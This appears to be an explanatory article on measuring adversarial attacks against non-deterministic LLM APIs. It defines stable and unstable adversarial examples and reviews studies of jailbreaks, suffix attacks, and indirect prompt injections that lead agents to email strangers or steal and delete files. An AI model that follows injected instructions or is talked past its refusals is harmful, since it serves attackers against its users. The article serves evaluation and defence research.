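# Stable and Unstable Adversarial Examples Against Non-Deterministic LLM APIs

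## Adversarial examples and models that answer differently each time

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or disallowed output. The term comes from research on image recognition and now also covers attacks on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Businesses and researchers usually reach these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the provider's computers and receive the model's reply. Many of these services return different replies to the same text. An adversarial example may therefore work every time or only occasionally, and sending it once is not enough to tell which.

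A trained image classifier typically applies a fixed calculation to the pixels, so a picture that fools it once will fool it every time, and one test is enough. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They searched for the change that most increased the network's error, and the same change could also mislead a second network trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such inputs as ordinary examples with a small, intentionally worst-case change that makes the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. One simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of their altered images of handwritten digits.

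The definition has since widened. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as any modified input that induces "misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. With LLMs, misbehaviour takes three main forms.

For an LLM, the closest equivalent of an altered picture is an altered question. A tester starts with a question that the model answers correctly (the clean input) and changes its spelling or wording without changing its meaning for a human reader. The attack succeeds if the model then answers incorrectly.

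In a jailbreak, the user asks for something the provider has trained the model to refuse, and words the request to get past the refusal. The output may be accurate, which is why the provider wanted the model to withhold it.

An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. The application combines this text with its developer's instructions, and the model may follow the hidden instructions as if they came from the developer. The attacker never has to query the model, because an ordinary user triggers the attack by asking for, say, a summary of the page.

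### How a model draws its reply

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the model then computes new scores with that token added to the text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

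$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Every token depends on all the tokens before it, so a chance draw near the start can change everything after it.

Temperature, written $T$, controls how far the draw favours the high scores. If token $i$ has score $u_i$, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j / T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores and sharpens the probabilities; a high one shrinks the gaps and flattens them.

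An invented example shows the size of the effect. A model has read a request that it should refuse, and only three tokens could start its reply. One begins a refusal and has a score of 2, one begins a question and has a score of 1, and one begins an answer and has a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, and their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99. Dividing each exponential by the total for its temperature gives the token's probability.

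| First token of the reply | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a refusal | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Opens a question back | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Opens an answer | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Both columns use the same model and request, but the reply starts as an answer about once in 11 queries at the higher temperature and once in 63 at the lower. The effects of temperature that researchers have measured on real attacks are less regular than this calculation suggests.

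With top-p, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the other probabilities to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. (This $p$ is a setting, unrelated to the probability $p$ that an adversarial example succeeds on one query.) The example now uses a top-p of 0.85, applied after the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the refusal token's probability is 0.665, which is below 0.85, so the software keeps the first two tokens and rescales them to 0.731 and 0.269. At 0.5, the refusal token reaches 0.867, so the software picks it every time. In both cases, the reply can no longer start as an answer, although it might still turn into one later.

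At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so in practice the setting means "always take the token with the highest score", which should make replies repeatable. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that a model still rarely gave the same response ten times in a row under settings meant to remove randomness, although the answer extracted from the response often varied less than the wording.

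### How one early token can turn a refusal into an answer

A single unusual token can matter because models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with one of two stock refusal phrases. Opening with a refusal prevents many harmful replies even in a model without safety training. When the researchers started that version's replies with a few words of refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words.

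The same dependence can also turn a refusal into an answer. Qi and colleagues compared a model with and without safety training, token by token, and found that the training had changed its probabilities mostly at the first few tokens. If sampling happens to produce a different opening, the model continues much as it would without safety training and will probably answer, with no further change to the input. In the invented example above, the 9% of replies that start as an answer are the ones at risk, and chance determines whether a given query gets one of them.

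Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, which complicates this picture. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four such open models. For each prompt they sampled eight stretches of reasoning, cut each one off after 20% of its length, and drew eight final replies from each shortened version. They scored how far the eight replies split between refusing and complying, on a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (an even split). All four models averaged below 0.2, roughly the score for a 95-to-5 split, so later reasoning seldom changed whether a model refused or complied.

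But the text of the first reasoning token no longer predicted the eventual refusal much better than guessing. The model's internal state at that token predicted it well, scoring 0.84 to 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This signal rises sharply while the model is still finishing the prompt, so much of the decision seems to depend on the input, before the software draws any token. In cases that the input leaves open, chance affects the outcome early.

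### What a single query records

Testers usually report how well an attack works as an attack success rate, the share of test items on which the attack counts as successful. A grader decides what counts as a success, and it may be a person, a simple rule that looks for certain phrases, or another LLM. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the grader a judge and defines it as a function that takes the response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The paper distinguishes the grader's verdict from what testers actually care about, for which the verdict is an often highly imperfect stand-in. The response also depends on the configuration, meaning everything that the tester holds fixed, including the model version, the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the temperature and other settings. Even when the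 configuration is fully documented, "attack success rate" can mean different things. One study may send each input once while another sends it many times and counts the best response, yet both call the resulting percentage an attack success rate.

An adversarial input might succeed on only the fourth and ninth of 10 identical queries. A tester who sent only the fourth would record the model as "broken", while one who sent only the first would record it as "safe". Both would have followed the procedure correctly, but a single result doesn't show how often the input works. If the input has a 0.2 chance of success on each query, two testers who each send it once will get contradictory results 32% of the time.

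A success rate averaged over many inputs doesn't show how reliably each input works. If a tester sends 100 different inputs once each and 20 succeed, those 20 might work every time and the other 80 never, or all 100 might work about a fifth of the time. The tester would have to send all the inputs again to find out which. In the first case, the same 20 would succeed again. In the second, about 20 would succeed, but only about 4 of them would be from the original 20. Blocking the original 20 would therefore solve the problem in the first case but barely reduce it in the second. The terms "stable" and "unstable" adversarial examples distinguish these two cases.

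In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, a post for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2024) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a user slips database commands into an input field. A database is deterministic, so a tester can learn from a single response. In Selvi's demonstration, an injected instruction failed on one query and worked when he repeated it word for word. A tester used to databases would have stopped after the failure and declared the application secure. Selvi advises repeating the same input several times and then verifying any apparent success, since an LLM may also invent details that make a failed attack look successful.

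Split verdicts turn up in larger samples too, even without an attack. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one kind of response. One model refused a request for a copyrighted passage 10 times, answered it partly 7 times and complied 3 times. The 20 queries combined four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw), so some of the spread comes from the change in temperature. But with the temperature fixed at 1.0, the five seeds alone still produced mixed verdicts on 12.6% to 23.6% of requests. Part of that remaining spread will come from the grader's own inconsistency.

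### Searching until something works

Attack research made the problem worse because testers usually stop at the first success. A tester tries alterations until the model gives a wrong output, records that input as an adversarial example, and moves to the next item. This is sound practice with an image classifier, but when a model samples its answers at random, a wrong output might come from either the alteration or the sampling.

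*In ChatGPT We Trust?* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early example from ChatGPT's first months. It took 65 yes/no and multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly and altered them by misspelling words, swapping in look-alike characters, substituting synonyms or paraphrasing the sentence. The attack success rate was the fraction of adversarial examples that ChatGPT answered incorrectly. Five methods used only the model's answer and were limited to 10 queries per question. Paraphrasing got a wrong answer on 65% of the items from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, with an average of 4.4 queries per item. That limit did not apply to a sixth method, which also used the model's stated confidence in each option and averaged between 33 and 92 queries per question, depending on the dataset.

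In the paper's most striking example, which used that sixth method, ChatGPT had to complete a sentence about birds that help a tree by carrying away its fruit. It chose the correct option, "reproduce", when the sentence contained the word "assists", but chose "conquer" when "assists" was changed to "assist". Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that a single character can change the model's answer. They may be right, but they ran the model at a temperature of 1, where the answer can also change when the same sentence is submitted again.

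Starting with questions that the model has answered correctly does not remove the doubt, because the model may not always answer them correctly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), drawing on repeated-query studies from medicine, education and software engineering, describes correctness and consistency as only weakly related. If the model gets a clean question wrong 10% of the time, a tester who tries 10 alterations that have no effect will still see at least one wrong answer with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The tester would then record a successful attack.

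Because ChatGPT's answers varied, Shen and colleagues repeated all their experiments five times and reported the means. They do not make clear whether repeating an attack meant starting a new search from the clean question or resubmitting an altered question that had already worked. Five searches would show how often the method finds an altered question that works, but measuring how often a particular altered question works requires submitting that same question repeatedly.

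## Defining stable and unstable adversarial examples

The per-query success probability, $p$, is the chance that one query with a given adversarial example succeeds under a given configuration. It equals the share of successes a tester would see after repeating the query a very large number of times without changing anything. Because $p$ describes the input rather than the outcome of a single query, it can distinguish an input that always works from one that works a fifth of the time.

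Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) put this in statistical form in a study of jailbreaks. Each prompt has its own fixed success probability $p$, and each attempt is like an independent toss of a weighted coin that comes up "success" with that probability. A tester can estimate $p$ from ten queries but cannot determine it exactly. The comparison holds only if every repeat starts a new conversation, because an earlier refusal in the same conversation would change the model's input.

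The coin stands for the grader's verdict on the reply, regardless of the reply's wording. If a model names the same wrong city in ten differently phrased sentences, it has failed ten times out of ten. A service that never returns the same reply twice can therefore still have a $p$ of 0 or 1 for a particular input. The tester must also use the same grader throughout. If the grader is itself an LLM that can reach different verdicts on the same reply, $p$ includes that inconsistency too.

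Sorting inputs into classes takes two more numbers. The clean input's failure rate, $p_0$, is the chance that the original question or request produces the same kind of failure under the same configuration and grader. The cut-off, $s$, is a high level that the tester states in advance, such as 0.95. Then an input is

$$\begin{cases} \text{stable} & \text{if } p \ge s \\ \text{unstable} & \text{if } p_0 < p < s \\ \text{ineffective} & \text{if } p \le p_0 \end{cases}$$

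The scheme assumes that $p_0$ is below $s$. If the model already fails on 97% of clean queries, an attack can add very few failures, so the tester should leave that item out. The unstable class is wide. With a clean failure rate $p_0$ of 0.01 and a cut-off $s$ of 0.95, it includes both an input that succeeds on 2% of queries and one that succeeds on 90%.

### Why the clean input sets the floor

Suppose a model answers 15% of clean queries incorrectly. If an alteration has no effect, the model will also answer 15% of the altered queries incorrectly. A tester who looks only at the altered queries will then report a 15% success rate for an attack that does nothing. Only a failure rate above the clean rate is evidence that the alteration has an effect.

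Researchers usually deal with this by discarding items that the model fails without an attack. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which rewords questions without changing their meaning, excludes from its success rate any questions that the model could not answer correctly before rewording. It also reports accuracy on both the original and reworded questions. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) applies a similar filter to prompt injection against Jev, a system that picks one action from a list and reports a probability for each. Such a system could pick the attacker's preferred action without an injection, and the paper counts targeted successes only among cases that passed a clean check.

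Random failures get past a filter that queries each clean question only once. If a model fails each of 100 questions 15% of the time, the filter removes about 15 of them, and an ineffective alteration will still appear to succeed on about 13 of the remaining 85. An evaluation must therefore compare each altered input's failure rate with that of its original.

For a jailbreak, the clean input is the plain request, and the model often fails to refuse it more frequently than the word "refuse" suggests. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) includes tests of undisguised harmful requests. At a temperature of 1.0, 12% of the requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B counted as successes with one reply per request, and 71% did with 1,000 replies. The model must therefore fail on many of those requests in only a small share of queries, too small for one query to reveal.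 Some of the rise may come from grading errors, which also have more chances to occur in 1,000 replies. In either case, a jailbreak that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may work no better than the plain request.

For an indirect prompt injection, the clean input is the same web page or email without the hidden instruction. The floor will often be close to zero, because little in a request for a summary would lead a model to forward the user's files to a stranger. An input with even a low $p$ then counts as unstable.

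An altered input can also have a $p$ below the floor, for example if odd spelling or an elaborate story makes a model more likely to refuse it than the plain request. The definition counts such an input as ineffective.

### The cut-off is a choice

The choice of 0.95 is mathematically arbitrary. An input at exactly that level still fails on average once in 20 queries, and whether that is reliable enough depends on the tester's purpose. A developer might replay a collection of known attacks after every change to the software and take a failed attack as a sign that the change has helped. With an input at 0.95, a single replay fails by chance 5% of the time even if the change did nothing. A cut-off of 0.99 reduces that to 1%. A cut-off of exactly 1 would be impractical because no finite run of successes can prove that the next query will succeed.

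Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, also had to choose a cut-off when they defined a kind of stability for images. They mostly used 0.7, called the choice arbitrary, and found that small changes to it did not significantly affect their results. Testers of LLMs can run the same check by sorting their inputs again at 0.90 and 0.99. If many inputs change class, the number of stable examples depends on the cut-off as much as on the model.

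The terms have no standard definition either. Monteuuis and colleagues write of a "consistent jailbreak", and other papers use majority votes. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which builds a set of misleading common-sense questions, runs a "stability retest" that repeats each candidate question five times at the same settings and keeps it if the most common verdict matches the original one. *Decision Hijacking* also applies a majority rule to five fresh calls for its attack that repeatedly rewrites the injected text, and reports the result as a "validated" success rate.

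A majority rule screens out flukes, which is what both papers need, but it sets a low bar for reliability. An input with a $p$ of 0.6 fails on 40% of queries, yet it succeeds on a majority of five queries 68% of the time. An input with a $p$ of 0.9 does so 99% of the time. Both would usually pass, so a reader couldn't tell that the first fails four times as often as the second.

### Requiring success in every repeat

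A stricter rule counts an input as stable only if it succeeds in all of $k$ repeats. Monteuuis and colleagues propose one under the name Consistency for Attack Success, after finding that a jailbreak prompt could work in only 5 of 10 attempts although the method behind it had a published success rate of 80%. If $r_j$ is 1 when the grader's verdict on attempt $j$ is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, the score is the product

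$$r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k$$

and a single failure makes it zero. They apply the rule in two places. While building an attack, they submit the same prompt $k$ times with different random seeds. When evaluating it, they ask the grader for $k$ separate verdicts, and demanding ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the reported success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. Repeated queries test the input, whereas repeated verdicts on one reply test the grader.

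The rule is easy to state and apply, but the label it gives an input depends on $k$. If the attempts are independent, an input with success probability $p$ passes with probability $p^k$.

| Per-query success probability | Passes 3 of 3 | Passes 5 of 5 | Passes 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.50 | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

If 100 inputs each have a $p$ of 0.9, a laboratory that uses three repeats will call about 73 of them stable, and one that uses ten will call about 35 stable. Two testers who both use three repeats will still give any one of these inputs opposite labels 40% of the time.

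Choosing $k$ therefore implicitly sets a cut-off on $p$. An input has an even chance of passing three repeats if its $p$ is 0.79, and of passing ten if its $p$ is 0.93. Monteuuis and colleagues also show that as $k$ grows, the expected share of prompts that pass falls towards the share whose success probability is exactly 1, so a tester who collects more data would find fewer stable inputs. With an explicit cut-off on $p$, extra repeats make the estimate more precise without changing the definition.

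The all-of-$k$ rule is well suited to a different purpose, measuring whether an attacker's plan will succeed. If the plan requires the same input to work on ten separate occasions, its chance of success is $p^{10}$. This number describes the plan rather than the input, whose $p$ is the same however many successes the plan requires.

### Other meanings of "stable" and "unstable"

Some jailbreaks append a string of characters, called a suffix, to a request. SmoothLLM defends against them by making several copies of each prompt, randomly changing some characters in every copy, and following the majority of the model's responses. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls a suffix "$k$-unstable" if the jailbreak fails whenever $k$ or more of the suffix's characters change. Here $k$ is a number of characters, not the number of repeats.

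Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on two open models and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially and levelled off above zero. They propose a looser term, "$(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable", for a suffix that succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. For one attack on Llama 2, their fitted curve drops below 5% at six changed characters.

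Both versions of the term describe what happens when the model receives altered text, whereas $p$ describes what happens when the text is identical, so a suffix can be stable in one sense and unstable in the other. A suffix might succeed on 98% of identical queries but almost never after six characters have changed. It would then be a stable adversarial example that SmoothLLM could easily stop. Another might succeed on 30% of identical queries and just as often after a few characters change.

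Research on image classifiers uses "stable" in a similar way. Bell and colleagues call a picture $(\gamma, \sigma)$-stable if the classifier gives it the same label with probability at least $\gamma$ after they add random noise of strength $\sigma$ to the pixels. They also measure how much noise a picture can tolerate before it stops meeting that standard, and found that for large networks, adversarial pictures tolerated significantly less than natural ones. Like the definition for LLMs, this one compares a probability with a chosen level, but the randomness comes from the added noise. If the pixels stayed the same, even a picture that loses its false label at the slightest noise would have a $p$ of 1.

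Some papers apply "stable" and "unstable" to identical queries but define the terms differently. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 80% of its replies fall into the same category. A request that the model always refuses is therefore stable, whereas the three-way definition would call such an attack ineffective.

"Stable" can also describe an average success rate. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), an LLM plays a con artist and improvises its side of the conversation. The researchers ran some experiments three times to check that the results were stable, meaning that the overall success rate changed little between runs. In one condition, the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 33.3% of the time in all three runs. They may have succeeded on the same third of the tasks each time or on a different third, and the attacker's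 messages could also change between runs.

### Stability belongs to an input and a configuration together

Since $p$ depends on the model and its settings, calling an input "stable" is incomplete unless the tester states the configuration. Ordinary programming tasks show this dependence even without an attacker. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) gave a model 20 small programming problems, three times each, at several temperatures. The model solved some problems nearly every time at every temperature and failed others almost regardless of temperature. It solved a third group in two of three trials, and it became less consistent overall at a temperature of 1.0. Three trials are few, but the results suggest that changing the settings matters most for inputs that neither succeed nor fail almost every time.

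A configuration also includes details that don't appear in any setting. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each prompt, with the model always choosing the most likely token. Their graders were deterministic, so each prompt should have succeeded either 49 times or never. Some prompts succeeded on only some of the replies, possibly because they had split the models across several GPUs. A user of a commercial API cannot see how the provider divides the work, so they measure $p$ for the service as the provider is running it at the time.

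Four invented inputs show how the classification works. All the rates are exact, the temperature is 1.0, and the cut-off is 0.95.

| Input | Clean failure rate | Per-query success probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an arithmetic question with one word misspelled | 0.02 | 0.97 | Stable |
| B: a forbidden request retold as a story | 0.01 | 0.30 | Unstable |
| C: a history question with synonyms swapped in | 0.60 | 0.60 | Ineffective |
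| D: an email with a hidden instruction | 0.00 | 0.90 | Unstable |

Input C produces wrong answers twice as often as B produces forbidden ones, but only B is an effective attack. The history question in C is hard for the model in any wording, and the synonyms don't change its error rate. A tester who saw only the altered inputs would wrongly rank C above B.

Input D just misses the cut-off. It would be stable at a cut-off of 0.90, and it would pass the all-of-three rule 73% of the time. It is useful to publish the estimated probability $p$ alongside the label so that readers can apply whichever standard they need.

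Now the tester lowers the temperature to zero and measures everything again, without changing the text of B or D. The model refuses the story in B every time, so B's $p$ falls to 0.00. The plain request's rate is now also 0.00, so B becomes ineffective. The hidden instruction in D works on 99% of queries, so D becomes stable.

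## Choosing a success rate that matches the number of queries

Two testers can agree on the success probability of every input and still publish very different attack success rates because they count over different numbers of queries. In the earlier example, the forbidden request retold as a story had a $p$ of 0.30, so it succeeds on 30% of single queries. Someone who sends the same text to the same model ten times will get at least one success 97% of the time, and ten successes about six times in a million.

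For an input with success probability $p$ and $k$ independent repeats, the formulas are:

| Rate | Formula | What a tester can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| One-query | $p$ | How likely the input is to work for someone who sends it once |
| Any-of-$k$ | $1 - (1-p)^k$ | How likely it is to work at least once for someone who sends it $k$ times |
| All-of-$k$ | $p^k$ | How likely it is to work every time for someone who sends it $k$ times |

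One query fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, the any-of-$k$ rate. A developer who wants to know how often a model will withstand all $k$ queries therefore needs $(1-p)^k$ rather than the all-of-$k$ rate.

The right success rate depends on how many queries someone can make and how many of them have to succeed. The any-of-$k$ rate applies to an attacker who can resend a jailbreak and needs only one forbidden answer. The all-of-$k$ rate applies when a single failure would ruin the plan. An operator who expects many people to send one query each can multiply the one-query rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of successes.

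### Two systems with the same average

Testers usually report a rate for a whole set of inputs. If the set has $n$ inputs with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its any-of-$k$ and all-of-$k$ rates are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^k$$

The tester has to apply the formula to each input and then average the results. Averaging the probabilities first and then applying the formula generally gives a different answer, and the error can be very large.

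The two systems discussed earlier would each produce about 20 successes if a tester sent 100 inputs once each. In system A, 20 inputs always succeed and the other 80 never do. In system B, every input succeeds on 20% of queries.

| System | One query | Any of 10 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% of inputs always succeed, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B: every input succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 89% | 0.00001% |

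An operator who only counts incidents would rate the two systems equally safe, because 1,000 queries spread evenly over the inputs will produce about 200 successes in both. But in A, an attacker who picks one of the 80 harmless inputs will never succeed, however often they repeat it, whereas in B any input will almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 queries. An attacker who needs ten successes in a row has 20 inputs to choose from in A and none worth trying in B. In the terms defined earlier, A has 20 stable adversarial examples and B has 100 unstable ones.

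A and B are extreme cases, and they mark the limits of what an average allows. If the one-query rate of a set is $\bar p$, then

$$\bar p \;\le\; \text{any-of-}k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar p^{\,k} \;\le\; \text{all-of-}k \;\le\; \bar p$$

Repeating queries makes no difference to System A's success rates and the largest possible difference to System B's. A mixed set of inputs falls in between. If half the inputs succeed 40% of the time and half never do, the one-query rate is still 20%, but the any-of-ten rate is 50%. The one-query rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a fifth of the inputs or nearly nine-tenths of them would succeed at least once in ten queries.

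### When published rates count different things

Attack research has produced comparisons that mix these rates. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a way to catch such comparisons, drawn from measurement theory in the social sciences. They treat a published success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity. They ask testers to define that quantity before measuring it, using what they call a probabilistic threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as a success, which population of harmful goals the test requests are meant to represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The tester must also choose an aggregation, the rule that combines the verdicts on separate attempts into one verdict for each goal.

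One-query, any-of-$k$ and all-of-$k$ success rates aggregate results differently, so they estimate different quantities even when the model, requests and grader are identical. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both estimates more precise but would not make the comparison more meaningful. They also object to the term "attack success rate" because the percentage is usually the share of goals that an attacker achieved, in any number of attempts, rather than the share of attacks that worked.

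Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one. The new method left each harmful request unchanged and varied only the sampling settings. It drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392, and a scoring model picked the most promising reply for the grader to judge. The established method ran 500 search steps to find a suffix to add to the request, then drew one reply.

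The 0.89 is in effect an any-of-392 rate, the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies succeeds. The scoring model could pick the wrong reply, but the rate rose only modestly when Chouldechova and colleagues had the grader check every reply instead. Over 392 draws, a request that the model answers 1% of the time will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%. By the upper limit above, an average one-query rate as low as 0.6% could produce 0.89. The rival's 0.31 came from one reply per request.

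Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective. It may be, but these two numbers are not evidence for that. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on Llama 2 chat models, the one-query rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, so the rival might well have come out ahead if only one reply per request had been counted. They suggest a fairer test that would instead give the rival more attempts, using 392 of the suffixes from its search and counting a request as broken if any of them worked.

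Readers can only spot such a mismatch if the paper explains how it counts successes, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define the success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. The comparison is also hard to correct afterwards. Readers could work out any of the rates from a record of every verdict on every query, but the logs available to Chouldechova and colleagues were too coarse, so they ran new experiments.

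### Repeating the plain request

If repetition alone can raise a success rate this much, an attack that uses many attempts should have to outperform a plain request repeated many times. Chouldechova and colleagues applied this standard to a comparison by Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. The comparison counted a jailbreak as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked, but its baseline was the share of plain requests that succeeded with a single reply. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison, the baseline was 0.31.

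Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 ± 0.04 and most of the others scored below 0.6. On these numbers, repeating an unaltered request would have worked better than most of the jailbreaks and almost as well as the best one.

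They used a different grader from Chu and colleagues, so they warn against comparing 0.83 directly with 0.88. They expect the two graders to agree on most replies, but a small difference in strictness could easily close the five-point gap or double it. The gap to the methods below 0.6 is harder to attribute to the difference in graders.

Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were also ones a model could reasonably answer, such as a question about using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break the provider's policy. Including such requests inflates the figures for both plain requests and jailbreaks, because both tests used the same set. The comparison between the two is therefore more reliable than the 83% is as a measure of danger.

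The experiment extends the clean-input baseline to repeated queries. An attack's any-of-$k$ rate has to beat $1-(1-p_0)^k$, where $p_0$ is the clean failure rate on a single query. A plain request that gets a forbidden answer on 3.5% of queries has an 83% chance of getting at least one in 50 queries. A tester who compares a jailbreak's any-of-50 rate with the one-query baseline of 3.5% would credit the jailbreak with a large effect even if it had none.

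### Whether an attempt repeats the input or changes it

Governments and developers have begun to report attack success rates by number of attempts, mostly for agents, in which an LLM uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* is an early example, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testers gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ordinary task and planted an indirect prompt injection in the data it would read. The injections were meant to make the agent carry out five harmful or unwanted tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom.

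The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt, and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The 80% must be the share of attacks that succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, since repeating an attack gives a better estimate of its average success rate but doesn't tend to raise that rate. CAISI cites the increase as a reason to test more than once wherever an attacker can easily try again.

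If every attack had worked 57% of the time, the success rate would have risen to nearly 100% over 25 attempts. Even an attack that worked 10% of the time would have had a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. So most of the attacks that never succeeded probably had success probabilities well below 10%, while many others succeeded on most queries. The agent looks more like system A than system B, with a substantial minority of attacks at intermediate success probabilities.

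CAISI repeated the same attack, but in other evaluations an "attempt" often means a new attack text. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document of test results published with the model in February 2026, the security firm Gray Swan measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan chose attacks that human participants had written for a contest and that had worked on several models. With 100 attempts, an attacker succeeded in 14.8% of cases against the model in its ordinary mode and in 21.7% when the model reasoned at length first.

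An any-of-$k$ rate over different inputs has a slightly different formula. If the inputs have success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, at least one of them works with probability

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

This reduces to the earlier formula when all the inputs are the same. When they differ, the result is a poor measure of stability. Suppose an attacker has ten texts that each work 10% of the time. Trying each one once gives a 65% chance of at least one success. A second attacker, with one text that works 65% of the time and nine that never work, has the same chance. Both would appear in a system card as the same any-of-ten rate. But when the two attackers send their winning texts again, the first succeeds 10% of the time and the second 65%.

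Changing the input also makes it harder to say why the rate went up. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran 36 variants of one jailbreak method on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 100 harmful requests. The average variant succeeded on 15.9% of the requests and the best on 81%, and for every request, at least one of the 36 succeeded. A paper could therefore report 15.9%, 81% or 100% as the method's attack success rate. Maple and colleagues argue that papers should publish all three, because a defender who looked only at the best variant would miss the requests that only other variants broke.

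They attribute the gap between 81% and 100% to the variants' different strengths. That is plausible, but they drew only one reply for each request and variant, so trying 36 variants also gave each request 36 chances to succeed by luck. Unless the model's replies were deterministic, running the best variant 36 times would have closed some of the gap. That run would be the natural baseline here, just as 50 plain requests were for the jailbreaks.

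Other evaluations let the attacker learn between attempts. In Anthropic's computer-use tests for Opus 4.6, where the model operates a screen by mouse and keyboard, an automated attacker could refine its text over 200 attempts. With extended reasoning and no added safeguards, the chance of success was 17.8% for a single attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. The formula for independent repeats does not apply here, because later attempts may be better than the first.

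| Evaluation | What changes between attempts | Fewest attempts | Most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nothing | 57% (1 attempt) | 80% (25 attempts) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | An automated attacker refines the text | 17.8% (1 attempt) | 78.6% (200 attempts) |
| Maple and colleagues, Mistral-7B | The settings of the attack | 81% (best variant) | 100% (any of 36 variants) |

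The percentages in the table come from different models, tasks and attackers, so they cannot serve as a ranking.

### Reading developers' figures

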